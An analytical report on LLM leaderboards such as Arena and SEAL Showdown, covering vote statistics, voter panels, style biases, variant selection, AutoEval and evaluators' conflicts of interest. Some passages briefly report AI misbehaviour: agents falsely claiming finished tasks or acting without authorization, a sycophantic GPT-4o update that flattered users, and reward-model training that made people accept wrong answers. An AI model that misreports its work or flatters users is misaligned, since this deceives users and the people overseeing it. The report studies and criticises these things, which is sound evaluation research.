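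Arena's users choose the tasks. In the week Arena analysed, writing code made up 17.5% of 160,480 tasks, research and lookup 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. People who give an agent confidential files at work may not bring them to a public site that hides which company's model will read them, so the index may be a poor guide to the settings where an unauthorized action would do the most harm.

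No independent check of the Alignment Index appears to exist. Outsiders would need a sample of full transcripts to do one, but Arena could not simply publish these because they contain users' own files and code. Arena could instead hire people to inspect the finished work in a random sample of sessions, including sessions the labeller had passed, and publish how often they disagreed with the labeller.

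Arena could also publish the rate at which users detect agents' false claims to have finished a task, which no text leaderboard has. It records which tasks users approved, and the Alignment Index identifies agents that made such claims. The share of those claims that users rejected would directly estimate the detection rate, apart from the labeller's mistakes.

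## The cost in votes, expert time and range of users

Arena could use records it already holds to estimate how often users catch an agent's false claims. Most other safeguards need new human judgements, and a ranking needs thousands of them. A leaderboard operator has to choose between a few people who know the subject and many people who resemble the public.

### How many votes separate two models

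Suppose two closely matched models meet directly n times and every vote picks a winner. By chance, the share of votes a model wins will differ from its true win rate, with a standard error of 0.5 / √n, or 50 / √n percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 6.95 rating points, and a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. The margin on the lead is therefore

1.96 × (50 / √n) × 6.95 ≈ 681 / √n rating points

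A 20-point lead means winning 52.9% of votes, and it takes about 1,160 votes to reduce the margin of error to 20 points. Detecting a lead half that size takes four times as many votes.

The time a vote takes depends on the judge. In an experiment reported in *HAL* (2026), people chatted with two models and chose the one that seemed more human, and the median decision took 3 minutes 24 seconds. The table uses that figure for a casual vote and assumes 30 minutes for an expert, who may have to run a program or open every source.

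| Gap in rating points | Better model's win rate | Votes needed | Casual voters' hours | Experts' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 11 | 95 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 66 | 580 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,640 | 260 | 2,320 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,550 | 1,050 | 9,275 |

For a 20-point gap, one expert would need more than 14 weeks of full-time work to cast the 1,160 votes for a single pair of models. If the true lead is exactly 20 points, that many votes have only an even chance of showing a lead larger than the margin of error. An 80% chance takes about 2,370 votes.

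The Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of votes needed, because votes between models A and C also help to place A against B. To compare any two of 20 models with a 20-point margin, a leaderboard needs about 116 votes per pair, or 22,000 in all, instead of 220,000. At half an hour per vote, this would still take one person 11,000 hours, or five to six years of work.

Extra votes reduce only the errors that come from chance. With a million votes, the polished model in the first illustration would still lead the more accurate one by 136 points, give or take 0.7.

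### Votes and margins on five leaderboards

Cohere's report on its own model, *Command A* (2025), notes that a new model often needs several thousand Arena-style ratings before its score is reliable, so Cohere compared its models with competitors on a fixed set of its own prompts instead. Alibaba's arena for image generators reports a model's score only after at least 10,000 comparisons, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). By the formula, that many comparisons gives a margin of about 7 points.

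Arena had more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but it divides them among many models and categories. The table compares the votes behind a single model's rating on five leaderboards. Where an operator published only a margin or only a vote count, the other is estimated with the formula.

| Leaderboard | Votes per model | 95% margin in rating points |
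|---|---|---|
| Arena, all text prompts (November 2025) | about 12,500 (estimate) | about ±6 (estimate) |
| Arena Expert (November 2025) | about 690 (estimate) | ±26 |
| Code Arena (June 2026) | about 8,700 on average | about ±7 (estimate) |
| SEAL Showdown, Scale's public-vote board | 7,423 to 23,844 (March 2026) | about ±5 to ±10 (September 2025) |
| Antidote (November 2026) | about 2,500 to 4,600 (estimate) | about ±10 to ±13.5 |

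The first two rows are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking), which led Arena Expert at its launch. The estimate for all prompts assumes that 5.5% of the model's votes were on expert prompts, the share for Arena as a whole. The Showdown vote counts are from a copy of Scale AI's leaderboard saved on 4 March 2026. Ties narrow the margins, so the estimated vote counts may be too high by about a third.

Arena Expert's filter keeps only about one vote in 18. Each expert vote is about 2.25 times as informative as a vote on all prompts, because the filter spreads the top 30 models over 84 points instead of 56. Arena still needs roughly eight times as many votes in total to separate models as well as it does on all prompts.

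Because voters have become stricter, a leaderboard now needs more votes in total to collect as many votes for a winner as before. Chen and colleagues found that the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner and left the number of ties unchanged.

The formula also treats every vote as if it came from a different person. Alibaba's arena uses a little over 200 evaluators, so 10,000 votes on a model means about 50 from each. If 5% of the variation in those votes comes from lasting differences in the evaluators' tastes, the 10,000 votes carry as much information as about 2,900 independent ones, and the margin grows from 7 points to 13.

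This problem is small on Showdown, where 95.3% of votes come from people who cast fewer than 20 each. It could be larger on Antidote, because specialists are scarce and a few of them may judge many comparisons. Surge doesn't publish how many specialists it uses.

### The price of an expert's time

According to Ion Stoica, one of Arena's founders, they asked experts to do the evaluating, but nearly all declined because they had no time. ZDNet Korea reports his account in an article about *Gaming the Arena*, a study of LMArena by Hind (2025), a researcher at the University of Manchester. ZDNet Korea used AI tools to write the article, so it is more reliable for the substance of his account than for his exact words. Another founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, argued on principle that people without a doctorate can also have valuable opinions.

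Stoica's account explains why Arena turned to the public. It suggests that too few experts will volunteer for a public leaderboard, so a company has to pay them and will probably want to earn the money back. Expert evaluation is still possible, as Scale and Surge have since shown by paying specialists to do it.

Expert voting may take less time than the table suggests. On Arena, Claude Fable 5 leads Grok 4.20 Beta by 10 points, and establishing that gap takes about 4,640 votes, or 260 hours at the casual pace. On Antidote the gap is 98 points, and establishing it would take about 50 judgements, or 25 hours at the assumed expert pace. If the wider gap comes from the judges rather than from Antidote's different prompts or model settings, using experts saves time overall.

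An operator could also collect expert judgements once and reuse them. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that write literature reviews, describes live arenas as "expensive to scale with experts" and turns experts' pairwise choices into a fixed dataset. An automated evaluator then uses examples from it to assess new systems. This saves most of the expert time, but catching any fault the experts never saw in the old answers depends on the automated evaluator.

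### Two panels meant to resemble ordinary users

Arena knows little about who votes. Its public vote log for 2023 and 2024, which Chen and colleagues used, identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address. According to ZDNet Korea, Arena's developers expected most voters to be AI enthusiasts and researchers. In September 2025, Scale and the research company Prolific each launched a leaderboard meant to represent a broader range of people.

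Scale's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, collects votes from contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for paid work on AI training data. Contributors get free access to a chat application with models from many companies. The application occasionally asks them to compare two answers during an ordinary conversation. One answer comes from the model they are already using and the other from a model Scale picks, and the application hides which is which until they vote. They can skip a comparison before seeing either answer, or opt out of voting altogether.

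*Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) promised "representative rankings" from users in more than 100 countries, with breakdowns by country, language, age, education and, later, profession. But Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that 88.6% of the users had attended or were attending university, their median age was 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. It also claims that more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but its "professional" category includes anyone with a bachelor's degree and a job in a professional field. Showdown's users are more varied than AI hobbyists, but they do not represent the general public.

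The breakdowns show that the choice of users matters. At launch, ChatGPT models led among people aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude models among people under 30, and tied with both Claude and Gemini models among people over 50. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Scale's later analysis of 108,176 comparisons, found that including the voter's profession in a statistical model significantly improved its predictions of votes, even after allowing for the topic. On coding prompts, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. The votes alone don't show whether the engineers noticed bugs that others missed or liked the way those models write code.

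*HUMAINE* (2025), from the research recruitment company Prolific, does more to make its voters representative. The company recruited more than 20,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, aiming for about 1,000 in each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant talked to two anonymous models for at least three turns about a topic from their own life, then chose a winner overall and on four other questions, including reasoning and trust. Prolific weighted the votes to match census data, so a group's influence depends on its share of the population rather than on how many of its members signed up.

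Prolific's leaderboard has 21,352 judgements on 27 models, or about 1,580 per model, which gives a margin of error of roughly 17 points. If each vote counted only towards the group Prolific recruited the voter for, each model would have about 72 votes per group and a margin of about 80 points. Prolific narrows that margin with a statistical model that uses votes from all the groups and assumes that they differ only moderately unless the data show otherwise. This is sensible, but a ranking for, say, Liberal Democrats then partly reflects everyone else's votes.

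Prolific found that age caused the most disagreement and political affiliation caused little. None of these differences changed the top of the ranking, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

Neither company checks whether the winning answer was correct. Prolific used GPT-4.1 to judge how often models completed their tasks, but left those results out of the ranking. Weighting changes how much each person's vote counts but doesn't help anyone notice errors, so if people of every age miss four errors in five, a perfectly weighted panel will too.

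Participants found it hardest to choose between models on trust, ethics and safety, and often called a tie. Prolific suggests that the best models may be equally safe, or that the question didn't apply to many conversations. People may also have had no way to tell which model deserved more trust.

### What Showdown's users reward

Scale measured how style affected Showdown votes. When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, it won 67% of the time and lost 20%. If the other 13% were ties, each counted as half a win, the longer answer leads by about 177 rating points. Few pairs differ that much in length, and a longer answer may contain more useful material, but the effect is far larger than most gaps between leading models.

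Users also preferred richer formatting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text, and both gained points when Scale adjusted for formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, fell from first place to fourth under Scale's full style control.

Answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale suspects that people read a delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, a delay can win votes regardless of what the answer says. But Scale warns that other factors could explain the correlation, and slower models may simply be better.

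### Why more reasoning didn't help GPT-5

Developers of reasoning models let users choose how much hidden reasoning a model does before it answers. Scale AI reported in an undated post, *SEAL Showdown*, that OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked lower among 22 models as its reasoning effort increased.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Rank with style control | Rank without style control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 18 |
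| Medium | 19 | 18 |
| High | 21 | 20 |

Scale described this order as the same with and without style control, but the low and medium settings tie without style control. Adjusting for loading time may have produced part of the pattern. Slow answers tended to win more votes, so the adjustment takes points away from slow models, and higher effort usually makes GPT-5 slower. In both columns, the votes show no gain for GPT-5 from extra effort.

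It is an odd result beside Arena Expert's launch ranking, where GPT-5 with high effort came sixth.

Scale checked whether its chat setting was to blame by asking annotators to write prompts to test the models. GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons against each of 11 opponents out of 12. With 55 to 84 votes per opponent, its results against o3, Llama 4 Maverick and o4-mini are too close to show a clear winner, but it clearly lost to the other nine. Scale reports 846 votes in total, but its counts for each opponent add up to 918, and it doesn't explain the difference.

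The loading-time result counts against impatience, the obvious explanation. People may instead dislike how GPT-5 writes after long reasoning, for example if its answers become dense. Style control adjusts for length and formatting but not for how hard a text is to read. Scale hasn't published the answers, so outsiders can't check this.

Users may also not notice the gain in accuracy. Suppose extra effort cuts GPT-5's error rate on everyday prompts from 10% to 5%, and voters notice one error in five. If the two versions make their errors independently and voters otherwise split evenly, the more careful version wins 50.5% of votes, a lead of about 3.5 Elo points. A leaderboard would need more than 38,000 votes comparing the two directly to detect that lead. Even if voters noticed every error, the lead would be 17 points, and a slight dislike of the more careful version's writing would be enough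 to outweigh it.

Everyday prompts may not need much reasoning effort. Most Showdown prompts require no more than an undergraduate's knowledge, and only 4% are reasoning tasks. Claude models with extended thinking beat their ordinary versions on Showdown's hard prompts but gained little on easier ones. This would explain why more effort doesn't help much, but not why GPT-5 does worse with more of it. GPT-5 also did no better on coding prompts at medium or high effort.

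Most likely, the prompts leave little room for improvement, voters miss much of the improvement there is, and something about the writing puts them off. The pattern varies by model. In Scale's March 2026 ranking, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.5 was one place above the ordinary version, while the thinking versions of four other Claude models were one or two places below theirs. Scale could test the explanation by running GPT-5's three settings on questions with known answers and asking Showdown users to vote on the responses. If the high setting was right more often and still lost, that would mean voters were penalising or ignoring accuracy.

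### Experts' questions and everyone else's

Experts would probably notice more of GPT-5's improvement, but they would also ask it different questions from other users. Gu and colleagues found that healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the health questions on Scale's chat application. The professionals wrote about 24% of the questions on surgery and on severe psychiatric disorders, but 2.5% of those on sleep and fatigue and 2.9% of those on skin conditions.

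A leaderboard that relies on doctors' own questions, as Antidote does, will test models more on surgical planning than on insomnia. A panel of ordinary users will ask what the public asks, including plenty about insomnia, but few of them will know if a model recommends a harmful dose of a sleeping pill.

An operator could combine public voting with expert judging by having specialists re-judge a sample of the public's votes. Re-judging 500 votes at half an hour each would take 250 hours. If one comparison in ten contained a wrong answer beside a right one, the sample would include about 50 such cases. If the public detected the wrong answer 20% of the time, those cases would give an estimate of that rate to within about 11 percentage points. The estimate would be rough, but it would take less than half the expert time needed to compare one pair of models 20 points apart, and it would apply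 to the questions people really ask. The specialists would still have to guess at details that only the person asking knew.

### A leaderboard for people who disagree

Even when a panel perfectly represents a leaderboard's users, combining its votes into a single ranking can hide disagreement among them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The Bradley-Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top, which are the three models the minority likes least.

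The same ranking can also come from a population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair of models, the share of people who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so a table of votes that doesn't record who cast them isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule from voting theory called local stability. A top k breaks the rule if more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to every model in it. In the example, the top three of a, b and c break the rule because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Their method fills the places in rounds, each time looking for models that suit users not satisfied by the earlier choices.

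They tested it in a simulation based on Arena votes, with 20 models and with prompt categories standing in for groups of users. The Bradley-Terry ranking broke the rule at the top four and top five places when users within each group mostly agreed, only at the top five when they agreed somewhat less, and not at all when their tastes varied widely. The new rankings never broke it. The fault in the current method therefore seems real but limited, at least when the groups are based on topics. Groups based on age or profession might disagree more.

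The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulation results. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that at most about 16/k of users will prefer some omitted model to a chosen set of k models. This guarantees nothing for a set of 16 or fewer, and the guarantee for a full ranking is looser still. The method also needs each user to make a series of comparisons chosen by the site, with more comparisons as k grows. About 60% of Showdown's users have voted three times or fewer, so an operator would have to rely on a smaller group of committed voters, who may be less typical of the public.

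The proposal could either help or hinder pleasing but wrong answers. If f is the model that agrees with whatever its users believe, and 40% of people like that, a pluralistic ranking puts f in the top three, while a Bradley-Terry ranking would put it last. But if the 40% are the people who check their answers, the pluralistic ranking puts their preferred model in the top three, even though the votes of the less careful majority would otherwise have kept it out.

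## Tuning to the leaderboard, secrecy and who pays the evaluator

A leaderboard can work well at first and stop working once developers build models to do well on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer can win more votes by making a better model or by learning what voters like, and readers can't tell which happened from a ranking based on votes.

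### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. Meta said so in its announcement, but the wording was easy to miss, and Willison had to correct his post *Initial impressions of Llama 4* after overlooking it.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena tested the released model, it ranked 32nd. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so readers could not have predicted from it how far the released model would fall. The Decoder notes that many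 models in the list had nearly the same score, so the drop is smaller in rating points than the change in rank suggests.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He may well have been right, since a model can learn that people like long, cheerful answers without seeing any test questions.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 closes this loophole by requiring a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests is the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. But the rule wouldn't have kept a pleasing model out of second place if Meta had released the experimental version.

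### GPT-4o and user feedback

OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the top of Arena in May 2024 with record scores. According to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than they expected on Arena.

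Arena's voters, much like ChatGPT's users, were choosing the nicer of two answers. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the internal tests may have missed improvements in how well the model helped with everyday tasks. Still, the account is the clearest report of a developer gaining votes without a matching gain on its own tests of ability.

OpenAI kept using these signals despite warnings from some of its staff. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In an early diagnosis, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

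Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the fault. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode supports the idea that experienced judges notice things that users' choices don't reveal, but their judgement helps only if it carries enough weight in the decision.

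The connection with Arena is weaker than people sometimes suggest. OpenAI doesn't mention Arena in its account of the withdrawn update, and the Journal gives no Arena score for it. The version that Willison reported in second place on Arena was from 26 March, a month earlier. So nobody has shown that Arena's voters rewarded the April model or that OpenAI trained it on their votes.

OpenAI later linked the two kinds of feedback itself. In a December 2025 memo, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals" and gave topping "things like LM arena" as an example of the goal. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, and that it had changed its training so that the feedback could not become too powerful.

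### Choosing the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how Arena let developers test many model variants privately, see their scores and release only the one they liked best. Most of its researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. In the first three months of 2025 they found 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the main text arena and another 16 on the image arena. Google had 10 on the text arena, and academic laboratories had none.

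Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison found this reply disappointing. It doesn't answer the objection, because the developer chooses which model to release after seeing the scores.

Picking the highest of several scores raises the expected result even if the variants are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. If the scores of N variants spread around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best one is expected to exceed the average by

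gain = m × σ

where m is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The researchers ran a simulation of this and reported its result in two ways that don't fit together, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and one of about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the numbers depend entirely on the spread that the researchers had assumed, which is correct. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

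That estimate is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a margin of roughly 12 points, or a standard deviation of about 6, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above the average. But real variants differ. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, the best-scoring one will appear to be about 33 points above the average. Fresh votes would remove about 5 of those points. The other 28 would remain because voters prefer that variant to the average one.

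Arena regards the lasting part as a benefit because testing helps developers find their best model. That is fair if voters can tell which variant is best. But if the variants are equally accurate and differ only in manner, the developer has found the most pleasing one. LMArena has promoted the service by saying that testing helps models "optimize for millions of real people's preferences".

Cohere's researchers also tried it on the real Arena. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer allowed to pick the higher score still benefits from the noise. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release by Cohere's internal measures. These scored 1097 and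 1059, with nine models between them, though the margins still overlapped slightly.

The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the developer's score as provisional until the score had 2,000 new votes. LMArena's later policy marks any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck, but not the 28 points in the example.

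### Who gets the data, and what training on it does

Every battle also sends a user's prompt to two models, and a company that serves its own model sees all the prompts that model receives. A company whose model runs on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of its model's battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

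Arena answered that open models account for 40.9% of its battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The low figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' estimate to 38.6%, so the two sides agree fairly closely. The researchers also found that models from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. This creates a feedback loop, since the developers of the models people like most also learn the most about what people like.

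The researchers also complained that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, and that open models were more likely to be retired. Arena promised to mark retired models. It answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025.

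To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
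|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 rating points, while the knowledge score stayed flat or fell slightly. Arena objected that the test used an LLM judge instead of human votes, so it can't support a claim about Arena's own ranking. The researchers point out that results on these prompts usually correlate very closely with Arena's ranking, but that correlation comes from models in general and could be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena data.

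The experiment doesn't show what the model learned. Nobody checked whether its winning answers were more often correct. It may have become better at the kind of request people make on Arena, which would be a real improvement, or it may have learned a style that makes GPT-4o more likely to pick its answers.

### What secrecy can stop

A developer can win a leaderboard dishonestly by training on its questions and their answers. Operators have several ways to prevent this, but these methods do little about a style that a model has learned.

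| Defence | Against memorised answers | Against a learned style |
|---|---|---|
| Private prompts (Scale's SEAL boards) | Works until the developer has seen the prompts | None |
| Testing a model only if its developer hasn't seen the prompts | Keeps the prompts useful for longer | Slight, because the developer can't test again and again against the same raters |
| Releasing data after 60 days (SEAL Showdown) | Good against recent prompts | Slight, because taste changes slowly |
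| Fresh prompts from users (Arena, Showdown) | Good, except for prompts that recur | None |

Collecting new prompts only partly protects against tuning to the leaderboard, because some prompts repeat. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's data therefore knows some of the next month's questions, and a 60-day delay makes that data older by the time a competitor can use it.

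Voters' preferences don't go out of date in the same way. Votes from two months ago will show that voters prefer longer answers, and voters almost certainly still do. Voters do become stricter, as Chen and colleagues found, but only gradually.

A developer can learn what raters like without seeing the prompts, by reading published votes, studying its own users' clicks, or buying training examples written by the same sort of people who do the rating. SEAL kept its prompts private, but a model trained to write tidy, well-documented code would please its raters on any prompt. Maverick's answers likewise didn't depend on knowing the questions in advance.

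Secrecy can make a learned style harder to detect. LMArena published Maverick's battles, so anyone could see the emoticons, but nobody outside Scale can search the SEAL comparisons for a similar habit. Releasing the prompts and answers after a leaderboard is retired would allow such a search without harming the ranking.

### AutoEval

On 30 July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which predicts a new model's rating before people have voted on it. It uses a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past votes to score how much voters would like an answer. Arena takes prompts and another model's answers from recent battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both sets of answers. It converts the gap between the scores into a probability of winning and feeds this into the usual rating method as if it were a vote. A ranking takes less than an hour.

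Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and predicting the ratings of models released later. The predicted ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two more than 90% of the time if they were over 10 points apart, and always if they were over 15 points apart. Arena ran the test itself, but it labels the scores as AutoEval on the leaderboard and updates them once enough people have voted, so readers can see how accurate the predictions were.

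A reward model that predicts votes accurately also learns the voters' mistakes. If four in five voters favour a polished answer because they miss an error in it, the model learns to favour that answer too. Arena reports that its model predicts voters' choices 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, and says those judges struggle when neither answer is clearly better. Some of the difference may come from details that people value and the judges overlook, and some from how well the model predicts which answers charm voters.

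Predicted scores also make it easier to choose among variants. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before live testing. In the earlier example, where variants differed by 15 points, picking the best of 27 gained about 30 points, not counting luck. Picking the best of 1,000 would gain about 49. A reward model could score all 1,000, which is more than any developer could put to a public vote.

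A developer that could score single answers would have a more powerful tool, because it could train on the scores directly. Wen and colleagues did this with a reward model based on Arena votes, and people then accepted many more of the model's wrong answers. Arena's launch post describes ratings for whole models, which are much harder to train on. But developers can build their own reward models from the votes Arena has published.

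The high correlation was also measured on models that developers built before AutoEval existed. It will probably fall if they start selecting variants by AutoEval score, because some variants will score well by exploiting preferences of the reward model that people don't share. Arena could watch for this by tracking the gap between each developer's predicted and live ratings.

AutoEval could also help against polished but wrong answers. Arena could give the reward model pairs of answers with a known error in the more polished one and count how often it prefers the wrong answer. This would take no new votes and would give a rough estimate of how often Arena's voters do the same.

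### Who pays the evaluator

All three companies earn money from developers they rank. Scale and Surge sell training data to AI companies, and Meta, whose models appear on public leaderboards, holds a large stake in Scale. Arena, whose 5 million voters are unpaid, sells evaluations to AI laboratories and charges by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* by the research firm Sacra. Sacra estimates that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026, eight months after it launched the service, and infers from this rapid growth that a few large customers provide most of the money.

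Scale and Surge might be tempted to design tests that suit the models trained on their data, which would also advertise the data. Arena earns more when developers test more variants, so it profits from the practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises. These incentives do not prove that any company has altered a ranking.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini object to private evaluation by companies that also supply data. They note that OpenAI and Cohere appeared as customers on Scale's website while Scale was ranking their models. They also argue that a ranking can be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. A company's raters may have similar tastes, and if the same people wrote a developer's training examples, that developer's model will write the way the raters like.

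They simulated this with two language models standing in for the staff of two data companies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost equal Arena ratings, each answered 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one model on each set of answers, then had both trained models respond to 805 new requests. As the judge, GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time. Changing the judge moved each model's rating by 44 points and the gap between them by 88.

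The test involved no shared prompts or leaked criteria, so the bias came from preferences alone. But a single language model's preferences are much more uniform than those of hundreds of human raters, and LLM judges are known to favour their own writing. The effect is probably smaller among people, and nobody appears to have measured it.

The companies' main defences are their procedures, such as Scale's private prompts and audits and Surge's use of specialists. These make it harder for developers to cheat and for raters to be careless, but they don't correct for tastes the raters share. Arena's defence is that the same rules apply to every developer. It also publishes some of its votes and its ranking code, which helped Cohere's researchers find the faults they complained about. An outsider couldn't produce a similar study of SEAL or Antidote.

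The published results don't settle the question either. GPT-5's low ranking on Showdown doesn't suggest favouritism towards a customer, but someone worried about Meta's stake could see it as bias against a rival. ChatGPT models also led among some age groups at Showdown's launch, which fits neither suspicion very well.

Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing their business with the developers they rank. They point to the barriers that financial firms must keep between divisions with conflicting interests, and recommend diverse, independent evaluators. A statement would help readers see which rankings to be suspicious of, but it wouldn't change the scores. A barrier between the sales and evaluation teams would prevent deliberate favours. Neither would remove preferences that raters picked up while writing training data, so the company would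 also need separate raters for writing training data and for evaluation.

An outside check for this kind of bias need not be expensive. Researchers could recruit raters who have never worked for the company to re-judge its comparisons between a customer's model and a non-customer's. If the company's own figure for the gap is already precise, about 60 judgements should give a 50% chance of revealing a bias of 88 points, based on the margin-of-error formula used for votes. These would take 30 hours at half an hour each. The same chance of revealing a bias half that size would require about 240 judgements, or 120 hours. The company would have to share the prompts and answers, which it could do safely once it had retired them.
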